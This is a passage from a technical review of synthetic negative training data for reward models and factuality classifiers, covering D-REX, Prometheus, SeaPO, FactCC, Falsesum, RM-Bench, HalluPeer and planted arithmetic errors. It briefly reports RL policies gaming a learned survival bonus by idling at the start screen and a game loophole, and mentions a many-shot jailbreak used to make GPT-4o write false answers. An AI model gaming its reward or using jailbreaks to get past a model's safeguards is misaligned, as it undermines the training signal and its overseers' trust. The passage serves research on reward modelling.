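| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX wins in every game except Pong, so it did learn more than survival. However, the fixed reward also beats the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. In those games, beating the demonstrator is weak evidence that the reward model understood the task. (The Q*bert score also comes from a known loophole in the game.)

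During training, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies collected it by staying at the start screen. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing, ranked below everything else. These were needed because random actions had produced only one kind of bad behaviour, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn to penalise other kinds.

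### Testing the noise assumption

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured how performance falls with noise in ten games and robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied from task to task. These curves fitted the data with an average R² of 0.996, against 0.812 for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. So more noise generally made behaviour worse, but equal increases in noise did not lower quality by equal amounts.

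A ranking can't express this difference. Take three runs with scores r₁ > r₂ > r₃ and hold the top and bottom scores fixed. The part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) − log σ(r₂ − r₃),

which is lowest when r₂ is exactly halfway between the others. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same scores as 0%, 50% and 100%. This treats the three scores as free numbers, whereas a real reward model must also fit many other runs, but the labels themselves contain no information about distance.

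Chen and colleagues replaced the ranking with a fitted noise curve and trained the reward model to predict the curve's values. They also replaced the cloned policy with one trained by a more robust imitation method. Together these changes raised the correlation with the true reward on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from 0.62 to 0.97. The curve alone raised it only to 0.65, and the new policy with the old ranking lowered it to 0.20.

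D-REX also had to change two of its tests so that runs continued after the robot fell. Normally a fall ends the run, which makes the total reward almost proportional to the run's length. Under that rule, any constant positive reward would have correlated nearly perfectly with the true reward.

In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) raise two further objections to noise. A random action does little harm while a robot is idle and a lot during a manoeuvre, so the same amount of noise can do different amounts of damage. A policy can also do worse than random. A robot that should run forward will mostly stay where it is under random actions, while a bad policy could make it run backward.

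They also tried degrading the policy, for example by increasingly penalising large network weights. This raised the correlation with the true reward from 0.94 to 0.996 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.74 on Ant. The policies did not get steadily worse as the penalty grew. Those with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one with a penalty of 10 acted randomly, so ranking policies by penalty would put some pairs in the wrong order.

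### Prometheus: answers written to a score

Text has no obvious equivalent of a random action, since random words would make a response unreadable. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, asked GPT-4 directly for answers at each level of quality. It wrote 1,000 scoring rubrics, 20 instructions per rubric, and five answers per instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5. They used the resulting 100,000 answers to train Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter LLM judge that writes feedback on a single answer and then scores it.

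If better answers had been longer, Prometheus could have learned to score by length. The prompt therefore gave GPT-4 the number of sentences in a top-scoring reference answer and asked for that many sentences at every score. It also told GPT-4 to base quality on the rubric instead of length, and to keep the rubric's keywords out of the answer. The answers then averaged around 200 tokens at all five scores. Kim and colleagues describe the sentence count as crucial.

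Other traces may have survived. On new answers made the same way, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores GPT-4 had been asked to write for, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's own grades. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to Prometheus's training on similar data, which is surely right, but that training could have taught it which answers deserve a 3, how GPT-4 writes when prompted for a 3, or both.

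On ordinary answers from other chatbots, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4's grades was about 0.47 on each of three benchmarks. The drop is hard to interpret because the instructions were also shorter and the target was now GPT-4's judgment. The untrained model's correlations on the same benchmarks were between −0.02 and 0.27, so a good part of the training transferred. Prometheus also had a reference answer in these tests. The correlation for a smaller version trained without reference answers fell from 0.46 to 0.35 on one benchmark.

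### SeaPO: planted errors at four severities

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes bad responses by editing good ones. It starts from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with responses from several models, and keeps the top-rated response to each prompt as the good one. The model being trained then rewrites that response to include a factual error, a logical error or a hallucination (something made up).

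Rao and colleagues train the language model directly with KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, and they use no separate reward model. Their experiments therefore measure how useful the negatives are for training the language model, and give only indirect evidence of what a reward model would learn from them.

The table shows average scores over tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness.

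| Model | Untrained | UltraFeedback negatives | SeaPO negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

SeaPO has the best average for all four models. Much of the gain comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that counts twice in the average. Llama3-8B rose from 36.2% to 55.0% on one of the two TruthfulQA measures, but its average without TruthfulQA fell by about 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B's average without TruthfulQA rose by about 2.3 points, mostly because it gained 9 points on MATH.

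To see whether the edits had worked, Rao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to check for the requested kind of error. It found logical errors in 45,815 edited answers and 11,249 original ones. If these counts cover all of the roughly 64,000 prompts, the judge found no logical error in more than a quarter of the edited answers, and the figures for the other two kinds of error are similar.

Some of the edits that did work are easy to spot. One prompt asks whether exams are the best way to measure knowledge, and the good answer is "False", followed by a list of alternatives. The edited answer keeps "False" but then claims that exams are the only way and that all the alternatives are invalid, a contradiction readers can notice without knowing anything about exams. Another edit changes a passage about atoms to describe tiny invisible fairies.

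The model under training rewrote every bad response but none of the good ones, so a classifier could tell them apart by signs of rewriting. Having the same model rewrite the good responses without adding errors would help separate the effect of rewriting from that of the errors, but Rao and colleagues do not report such a control.

For its severity experiment, SeaPO made four versions of the data. The prompts specified minor, moderate, major or critical damage, but not the kind of error. "Critical" meant that almost everything was wrong. SeaPO then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each version.

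| Severity | Average after training | TruthfulQA | Writing quality of the negatives (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 64.3 | 42.4 | – |
| Minor | 66.4 | 49.8 | 7.30 |
| Moderate | 67.4 | 52.3 | 7.05 |
| Major | 68.5 | 55.6 | 6.51 |
| Critical | 64.4 | 45.7 | 3.46 |

The average rises until the "major" level, then falls almost back to where it started. Rao and colleagues conclude that negatives need recognisable errors but must otherwise be reasonably good. The steps between the milder levels are only about one point each, in single runs, so the final drop is the more reliable result.

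The last column helps explain the drop. It shows scores from a judge that Rao and colleagues told to ignore factual errors and grade only structure, fluency, relevance, depth and consistency. Critical edits scored about half as much as the others, so they were badly written as well as wrong. A model can learn to avoid such answers without getting better at facts or reasoning. However, the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that very large differences simply make poor training examples.

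### Three edits, six pairs

SeaPO makes one bad version of each answer. Degrading the same answer repeatedly gives more pairs, but it also introduces a cue that single edits don't have. Suppose someone asks about the first Moon landing, and the original answer is "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." Three edits give four versions:

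| Version | New edit | Total edits |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 |
| B | "Aldrin" becomes "Aldren" | 1 |
| C | "1969" becomes "1959" | 2 |
| D | "Michael Collins" becomes "Yuri Gagarin" | 3 |

Ranked in this order, the four versions form six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The chosen version has fewer edits in every pair. A reward model with no information about when the landing took place can therefore get all six right by scoring each answer as minus its number of edits.

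It would also give the misspelling as much weight as the wrong year. As with noise levels, the labels record only the order. If we keep A and D 6 points apart, the loss is lowest when the three gaps are about 1.95, 2.1 and 1.95 points, whatever the edits were.

A reward model isn't given the number of edits, but it can estimate the number if edits leave traces, such as an odd word or a contradiction. Suppose it detects each edit half the time, and detects a given edit either in every version that contains it or in none. It then ranks two neighbouring versions correctly 75% of the time, counting ties as coin flips. This rises to 87.5% for versions two edits apart and about 94% for A and D. The average over the six pairs is 82%, even though the model misses half of the edits.

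Models can learn counts from pairs. In an experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), the chosen responses had three sections with bold headings and the rejected ones had two. After training on these pairs with DPO, a small Llama model went from about 6 such sections per response to 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to prefer more headings in general, even far beyond the three in the chosen responses.

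Repeated degradation is used in practice. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual language model, includes a prompt that shows the generator everything it has already damaged and, at each step, requests one new kind of fault, such as wrong facts, contradictions, missing parts or typos. The prompt also calls for a drop in quality that is "significant and hard to miss", which makes the labels more reliable but gives a reward model few examples of subtle faults.

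### Breaking the link between edits and labels

One remedy is to give every version the same number of edits, so that the count no longer predicts the label. In the Moon example, A would get three harmless edits, B two harmless and one harmful, C one harmless and two harmful, and D three harmful.

This works only if harmless edits leave the same kinds of traces as harmful ones. Replacing "while" with "as" does little to disguise a changed date. Writing "July 20, 1969" for "20 July 1969" works better, because both responses then contain altered dates and the reward model can separate them only by whether the dates are right. Someone also has to check that the harmless edits really are harmless.

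Another remedy is to include edits that improve a text, as *RMBoost* does. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trains reward models for writing on paragraphs that language models wrote and experts then improved. Mixing these pairs with ones where the edit made the text worse would stop edits from always counting against a response. But because the experts are human, a reward model might learn to score human wording above model wording.

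Developers could also write every version from scratch, as in *Prometheus*. There would then be no edits to count, but the versions would again differ in tone. Or developers could make only one named attribute worse, as Srivastava and colleagues do.

They can easily test whichever remedy they choose by making one, two and three harmless edits to correct answers, then scoring the originals and the edited versions. If the score falls as the number of edits rises, the reward model is penalising the editing itself.

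Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, offer a more general way to choose pairs. Their measure combines the difference in reward between two responses with the distance between them, and favours pairs that differ a lot in quality but little in other ways. Models trained on datasets that scored higher on this measure were generally better. Small edits keep the distance small, but such a measure can't show whether the few remaining differences are the right ones.

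### How large the quality gap should be

As with RLCD's prompts, a wider gap makes the labels more reliable but leaves less to learn from each pair. Brown and colleagues favored reliable labels on their robot tasks by dropping pairs of noisy runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. In a chain of edits, however, the pairs with the widest gaps are also the ones whose labels are easiest to predict by counting edits.

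*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) attributes the smaller benefit of wide gaps to the loss function. If the chosen response leads by u points, the size of the update from the pair is proportional to σ(−u), which falls from 0.5 for a tie to about 0.002 for a lead of 6.

The broadest evidence comes from Geng and colleagues. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. They had GPT-4o rate samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, on each dataset with DPO and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks.

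Performance rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The gap mattered more than the quality of the chosen responses, provided these weren't much worse than what the trained model could already write. Pairing responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion one raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from a dataset that relied on much stronger models and GPT-4o's ratings. But choosing the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32-billion or 14-billion one made the trained model worse despite the positive gap, perhaps because it learned to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

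The two responses in each pair come from different models, so authorship predicts every label. The experiment therefore can't show how many errors to plant in an answer by a single model. It also found no decline at large gaps, whereas SeaPO's critical edits were nearly useless. The kind of rejected response may explain the difference, since even the smallest Qwen model's responses were attempts to answer well.

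Other experiments measured the gap with scores for individual responses, and they disagree about the upper end:

- *AIR* (2025) found that gaps of 2 or 3 points worked best, beating smaller gaps by 1.3 points on average and larger ones by 5.4.
- *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) got the best results with a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean reward, instead of the lowest-scoring one.
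- *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found that gaps of 3 or more did at least as well as gaps of 2 on most measures, and better than gaps of 1 on all of them.

All three found that small gaps did poorly. The usual explanation is that the scores are noisy, so a response that leads by one point may not be better. This applies less to constructed pairs, because planting a definite error makes the label right however small the error is. A small gap could then help, since the model has to find the error to tell the two responses apart. But these experiments tested language models trained directly on the pairs, so they don't show which gap would best teach a reward model to detect natural errors.

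## Planted factual errors in summaries, answers and peer reviews

Researchers have trained models on planted errors in summaries since at least 2019 and tested them on natural errors that people found. Summaries suit this because whether a claim is an error depends only on the article. Most of the models are classifiers that take an article and a summary sentence and estimate how likely the two are to agree. Such a classifier can also rank two summaries of the same article, so it can serve as a reward model for factual accuracy.

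### FactCC: errors planted by rule

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier called FactCC to check news summaries. At the time, up to 30% of the summaries that models wrote contained claims that didn't match the article, but nobody had a large set of labeled examples. They made their own by taking random sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which agree with the article by definition, and changing them with four rules:

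| Rule | Original | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |

The replacement names and numbers come from elsewhere in the same article, so a journalist wrote nearly all the words in both the correct and the false sentences. The training set also contains paraphrases made by machine-translating sentences into another language and back. These are labeled correct, but the rules also make false versions of them, so signs of translation don't reveal the label. For the same reason, both correct and false sentences contain random duplicated and missing words.

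The swaps are easier to spot. The rule treats people, places and organizations as interchangeable, so it replaced the Charlton coach's name with "Bordeaux". A classifier could learn to reject names of the wrong kind without using the article.

FactCC is a version of BERT, a small language model from Google, trained on about a million of these examples. The test set has 503 sentences that ten real summarizers wrote and the researchers labeled. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%, which averages its accuracy on correct sentences and on faulty ones, so guessing scores 50%. BERT models trained on two large human-labeled datasets for related tasks scored about 52%. Training on planted errors clearly helped FactCC detect real ones, although Kryściński and colleagues also used 931 human-labeled sentences to choose the best version of the model. Most of its remaining mistakes involved errors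 of common sense, which are easy for people to see but hard to express as a rule.

### Real summarizers make different mistakes

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared planted errors with the ones summarizers make. They checked 100 summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, written by BART, which was then one of the best summarizers. Of the errors they found, 60% were names, events or details that appear nowhere in the article. FactCC's swaps can't produce an invented name or number because the replacement always comes from the article.

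Errors were rarer in summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, appearing in 14% of summaries. Few were inventions, and most came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary described two boys as in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there.

Goyal and Durrett then trained three types of classifier on FactCC's kind of errors, and also on errors from a paraphrasing model. The model's tenth-best paraphrase of a summary is more likely to contain a mistake than its best one, so they treated new information in the tenth as false. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three classifiers.

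| Training data | New planted errors | Real errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Real errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | over 90% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | over 90% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labeled XSum summaries | – | 56% at best | 66–79% |

On XSum, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of planted errors did barely better than chance, while training on 2,000 human labels brought one of them to 79%. Scores on new planted errors didn't reflect this poor performance. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, those scores stayed constant during training while accuracy on real errors rose and fell, so they couldn't have been used to choose which version of the model to keep.

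Poor transfer could come from artifacts or from a mismatch in the kind of error. The count of BART's errors is evidence for the mismatch. So is the last row of the table, where the classifier trained on natural errors from XSum did almost as badly on the other dataset as the planted-error classifiers did on XSum. At least part of the problem is training on one mix of errors and testing on another, which can happen with natural errors too.

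Errors in the summaries labeled correct may also have contributed. This kind of training data uses the published summary as the correct example. In XSum, that summary is the first sentence of the article, and it often contains details that the rest of the article lacks. Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate by Maynez and colleagues that 75% of these summaries have such problems. A classifier trained on them would probably learn to accept unsupported details, which are BART's most common errors.

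### Repairing planted and real errors

In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar gap with a model that repairs errors. They swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns in 30% of a large set of human-written summaries and trained BART to restore the originals.

The model restored 62% of 5,780 summaries with new planted errors, but repaired 11 (18%) of the 62 sentences with real errors in the FactCC test set. The true gap is probably wider, because a planted error counted as repaired only if the result matched the original word for word, whereas people judged repairs of the real errors by their meaning.

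One failure shows how planted errors differ from those a summarizer makes itself. An article about an attack reported 147 deaths, 142 of them students, and 19 people in critical condition. The summarizer merged these facts into "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition." The correction model replaced 147 with 19, as it had been trained to do, but left in "including 142 students." Fixing the sentence also required removing that phrase, which is never necessary when undoing a swap.

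The model also edited real summaries less often. It edited 19 of the 62 faulty sentences and 39 of the 441 correct ones, damaging five of the correct ones. In the test with planted errors, it had edited 26% of the summaries that contained no error.

### Falsesum: errors written by a model

One response to these results was to plant more realistic errors. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) used T5, a Google language model, to write them. T5 learned the task from correct summaries alone. A program blanked out phrases in a human-written summary, and T5 learned to fill in the blanks from a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary. To plant an error after training, the program removed the right phrases from the list, so T5 had to use wrong ones.

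In this way, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." This kind of error misuses information from the article. The other kind adds invented details, which FactCC's swaps can't do. For these errors, the right phrases were already missing during training, so T5 learned to make up something plausible. For example, a summary in which a group called the Alliance presses for action at a climate conference became one in which it plans to limit emissions.

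However, a model doesn't always make the mistake it is meant to make. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the false summaries by hand and found that only 86% of those meant to misuse the article and 81% of those meant to invent something were inconsistent with it. In the rest, T5 had picked a phrase that meant much the same as the original or had guessed the original itself. T5 also sometimes copied from the article when it should have invented something, and only 65% of the summaries meant to contain an invention had that kind of error.

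They also ran a response-only test, training three classifiers to tell correct summaries from false ones without the article. For comparison, they did the same with FactCC's data and with DocNLI, a dataset that includes news summaries in which a language model replaced words and sentences. No such test is reported for any of the reward model pipelines described so far.

| Classifier, without the article | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
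|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 50.8% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 60.4% | 70.4% | 56.1% |
| BiLSTM (a small network that reads words in order) | 68.3% | 73.0% | 57.6% |
| RoBERTa (an improved BERT) | 82.2% | 78.5% | 69.4% |

RoBERTa can identify 82% of FactCC's examples without the article. Goyal and Durrett's classifiers scored over 90% on such errors with the article, so much of that score didn't require fact-checking. The bag-of-words model does much worse, which suggests that the signs of corruption in FactCC are mainly in how the words fit together, as with the coach called Bordeaux. In DocNLI, word choice alone reveals much more.

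Falsesum's errors are the hardest to spot, but 69% accuracy is still far above chance. Some of that accuracy may be legitimate, since children are unlikely to face fraud charges whatever the article says. With only the two weaker classifiers, Falsesum's errors would have seemed almost undetectable.

### Fewer traces and better transfer

To test transfer, Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI plus 100,000 examples from either Falsesum, FactCC or DocNLI. MNLI is a dataset of human-labeled sentence pairs in which the first sentence either implies the second or doesn't. On four sets of real summaries, the average score was 74% with Falsesum, 69% with FactCC and 55% with DocNLI.

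Falsesum has the fewest traces and transfers best, but the other two datasets don't follow this pattern. DocNLI's false examples were slightly harder for RoBERTa to spot than FactCC's, yet DocNLI transferred far worse. A low score on the response-only test is therefore not enough for good transfer, because the planted errors also have to resemble the ones the classifier will later be used to detect.

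The gain from planted errors also depends on the baseline. A RoBERTa trained only on MNLI, with no planted errors, scored 67% when it compared the summary with the article one sentence at a time. Against that baseline, which takes much more computation, FactCC's advantage is about 2 points and Falsesum's is about 7.

Much of Falsesum's advantage over FactCC appears in summaries that copy most of their wording from the article. The FactCC-trained model accepted nearly all of these summaries and scored close to 50% on them. It had apparently learned to treat overlap with the article as a sign of accuracy, and a response-only test can't detect that shortcut.

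Removing the errors that misuse the article from the Falsesum data lowered the average by 5.0 points, and removing those that invent information lowered it by 2.2. Keeping only one version of each summary, either the correct or the false one, lowered it by just 1.1. Exact matching of correct and false versions is the main attraction of editing, but here it contributed much less than the kinds of error did.

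### RM-Bench: planted errors as a test for reward models

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used planted errors to test reward models in *RM-Bench*. GPT-4o answered 519 factual questions, and these answers became the chosen responses. It then wrote a version of each answer with a factual error. Because GPT-4o normally avoids stating falsehoods, the researchers used a "many-shot jailbreak", a long prompt full of examples of the unwanted behavior. People checked each pair and dropped it unless the original was correct and the error was real.

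The benchmark includes only about a quarter of the questions. The paper's text gives 183 pairs, but its table gives 129, as does *Patterning in Practice* (2026). These pairs make up the chat part of RM-Bench and are a small share of its 1,327 prompts. The mathematics and code parts use errors that GPT-4o made on its own. It attempted each problem several times, and Liu and colleagues picked one attempt that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety part pairs good responses with needless refusals or with harmful answers, which a different model wrote.

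Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The rejected response has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" comparisons, and the chosen response has it in the three "easy" ones. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style.

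In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the false one says quantum entanglement. One reward model scored them almost equally, at 4.48 and 4.47. When the false answer had an extra clause at the end, its score rose to 4.66.

In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is below chance. Newer models do much better. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists averages of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own system. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives separate scores for each part, but not for those two models. The first row below shows the 2024 leader.

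| Reward model | Chat (planted errors) | Mathematics (natural errors) | Code (natural errors) | Hard comparisons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 76.4 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 85.0 |

Between the first and last rows, the score rises by 33 points on natural errors in mathematics but by only 7 on planted factual errors. A likely reason is that an 8-billion-parameter model can work through a mathematics problem before judging the answers, but can't reason its way to a fact it doesn't know. The very high averages don't show whether the best models have closed this gap. The four parts count equally, so a model averaging 92.8% could score as low as 71% on chat if it were perfect on the other three.

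Planting the errors also made the answers longer. In the chat part, the detailed rejected responses average 406 tokens and the detailed chosen ones 351, and the formatted versions differ by a similar proportion. In mathematics, where the errors were not planted, the rejected and chosen responses are almost equally long. A preference for short answers therefore helps a reward model on planted errors, and a preference for long ones hurts it, regardless of how well it detects factual errors.

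The nine comparisons limit this effect, because a reward model that always prefers the shorter answer would get the hard comparisons right and the easy ones wrong, for a score of at most six out of nine, or 67%. Still, a preference for shorter answers may have helped SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which had the highest chat score among the 20 leading models of 2024, at 78.6%. It did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones and was close to chance in mathematics and code.

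Liu and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's RM-Bench score predicts how well a language model performs after training with that reward model. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but it is based on only four reward models and could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### HalluPeer: planted errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favorable recent evidence for planted errors. They built a dataset for finding false statements about a paper in its peer reviews, using about 38,000 human-written reviews from the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, planted the errors by rewriting single sentences according to instructions for 205 types of error, such as changing the year of a citation or overstating a comparison.

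A second prompt asked Qwen whether the new sentence meant the same as the old one, and the pipeline discarded the new sentence if it did. This check doesn't use the paper, so it can confirm that the meaning changed but not that the new statement is false. If a reviewer calls the results "promising" and Qwen changes the wording to "very promising", the edit counts as an error.

Lin and colleagues then trained detectors on the data. On NeurIPS reviews with planted errors, Qwen3-32B classified 90% of reviews correctly after training, up from 63% before. Qwen2.5-3B, about a tenth of the size, reached 84% after training, while GPT-5.2 scored 58% without any. The small model may have beaten GPT-5.2 because it had learned what the dataset counts as an error, or because it had learned to recognize sentences that a language model had edited.

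To rule out the second explanation, they had two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, plant new errors. The detector trained on Qwen's errors did almost as well on Mistral's and slightly better on Llama's. For whole NeurIPS reviews, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 89.8% on Qwen's errors, 87.8% on Mistral's and 91.7% on Llama's.

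This is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on patterns specific to Qwen's writing, but it doesn't rule out patterns that all three models share. In every case, a language model followed the same kind of instruction to rewrite one sentence in a human-written review, and the clean reviews contained no rewritten sentences. FactCC had included paraphrases in both its clean and corrupted examples in 2019, but Lin and colleagues, like SeaPO, report no control with harmless rewrites in the clean examples. Lin and colleagues also don't report a response-only test.

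### Twenty real errors and 252 false alarms

A test on real reviews avoids the problem because no model planted the errors. Two experts read 1,161 NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found false statements in 20 of the reviews. The trained detectors had learned only from planted errors in ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 clean reviews | Share of alarms that were right |
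|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors but also wrongly flagged 252 reviews, a false alarm rate of 22.1%. Someone who followed up every alarm would read 272 of the 1,161 reviews to find the 20 with errors. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught only four or five of the errors. With so few real errors, though, the share the model would find in a larger sample could plausibly be as low as 83%.

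The false alarm rate was also higher than on the benchmark, where the scores of a detector trained on the same ICLR data imply a rate of about 13% on clean NeurIPS reviews. One reason may be that the benchmark includes only reviews whose main points the conference's final assessment adopted, and these reviews are probably easier to recognize as sound. Lin and colleagues also found that the detector sometimes flagged reviewers for repeating exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing.

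In a separate check on a larger set of real reviews, they inspected 200 of the detector's alarms and confirmed 11. Several of these closely resemble planted errors. One reviewer wrote "phi-3" where the paper used Phi-2, and another asked about a threshold of 0.5 when the paper had set it to 0.2. However, the experts saw only cases the detector had flagged, so the confirmed errors would be expected to resemble those it was trained on. The 20 errors that the experts found on their own are better evidence.

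### What changed since 2021

The HalluPeer result looks much better than the near-chance results on XSum, but the two tests differ in several ways. HalluPeer's planted errors are more varied, with 205 types instead of a handful of rules. Its real errors come from people who misread or misremember a paper, and some look like swapped names and numbers, whereas most of BART's errors on XSum were invented information.

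The biggest difference is probably how well each model could do the task before training on planted errors. BERT could barely do it, and FactCC's data raised its balanced accuracy on real summaries from about 52% to 74%. Qwen3-32B could already find 19 of the 20 errors in real reviews. Training still helped, raising its balanced accuracy from 83% to 89%, mostly by reducing false alarms. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B gained more, from 68% to 78%.

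False alarms matter more if the detector is used as a reward model. A generator trained against it would learn to avoid whatever it flags, including accurate quotations of a paper's bold claims. The prompted Claude Opus 4.7 looks like the better choice for this purpose. It missed three of the real errors but raised only three false alarms, and it was not trained on HalluPeer's planted errors.

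## Planted mistakes in mathematical reasoning

Planted errors in summaries often transferred poorly to real ones, likely in part because summarizers make different kinds of mistakes. Arithmetic allows a cleaner test because a program can check every step and researchers can measure how closely planted errors match a model's own, as others have tried to do for bugs in code. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, planted multiplication errors that included, digit for digit, nearly all the mistakes their models made. The trained models still recognized far fewer natural errors than planted ones.

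### Wrong steps followed by corrections

Wu and colleagues tried to teach a language model to notice and fix mistakes by showing it wrong reasoning steps, an idea that came from self-driving cars. A driving model that had learned only from correct driving slowly drifted onto the edge of its lane, because it had never had to steer back. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera at random during training and teaching the model to return to the lane.

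They used two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, and three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2). In a fifth of the training solutions, a program picked one to four steps at random and replaced each with three new ones:

1. A wrong step, such as "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252" (the correct sum is 96252).
2. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake".
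3. The correct step.

The training loss excluded the incorrect step, so the models learned to write the admission and the correction but not the mistake. Each model also had a counterpart trained only on correct solutions.

To make the planted errors realistic, Wu and colleagues looked at the multiplication mistakes of models trained on correct solutions, then wrote six rules to imitate them. Half of the errors in addition steps add or drop a carried digit. The rest change one or two digits or add a random number between −100 and 100. In Sudoku, half of the planted errors are illegal moves. The other half fill a cell that still has more than one possible number, which counts as an error even if the number turns out to be right.

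### How well the planted errors matched

Wu and colleagues then compared the planted errors with the twins' own mistakes, using 100 multiplication solutions in which a twin had made a mistake. They cut each solution off just before the first wrong step and had the program plant 10,000 errors at that point. The twin's exact mistake appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama 3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma 3.

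One appearance in 10,000 is a weak requirement, but many of the matching mistakes appeared far more often. For about 70% of Qwen2.5's mistakes and 30% of Gemma 3's, the program produced the same wrong step more than 15% of the time. The paper reports no such check for Sudoku.

### Recognition of natural errors

In the main test, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off right after its first error and let the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognized if the next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The errors came from the planting program or from the twin. The twin's errors are natural, although they may differ a little from those the trained model would make.

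| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition also fell sharply in the other three combinations of model and task, so Qwen2.5 on multiplication is the only mild case. Even there, the model corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct a natural error, it simply wrote the same wrong step again. (Elsewhere the paper says that models which recognize an error without correcting it almost always repeat it, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.)

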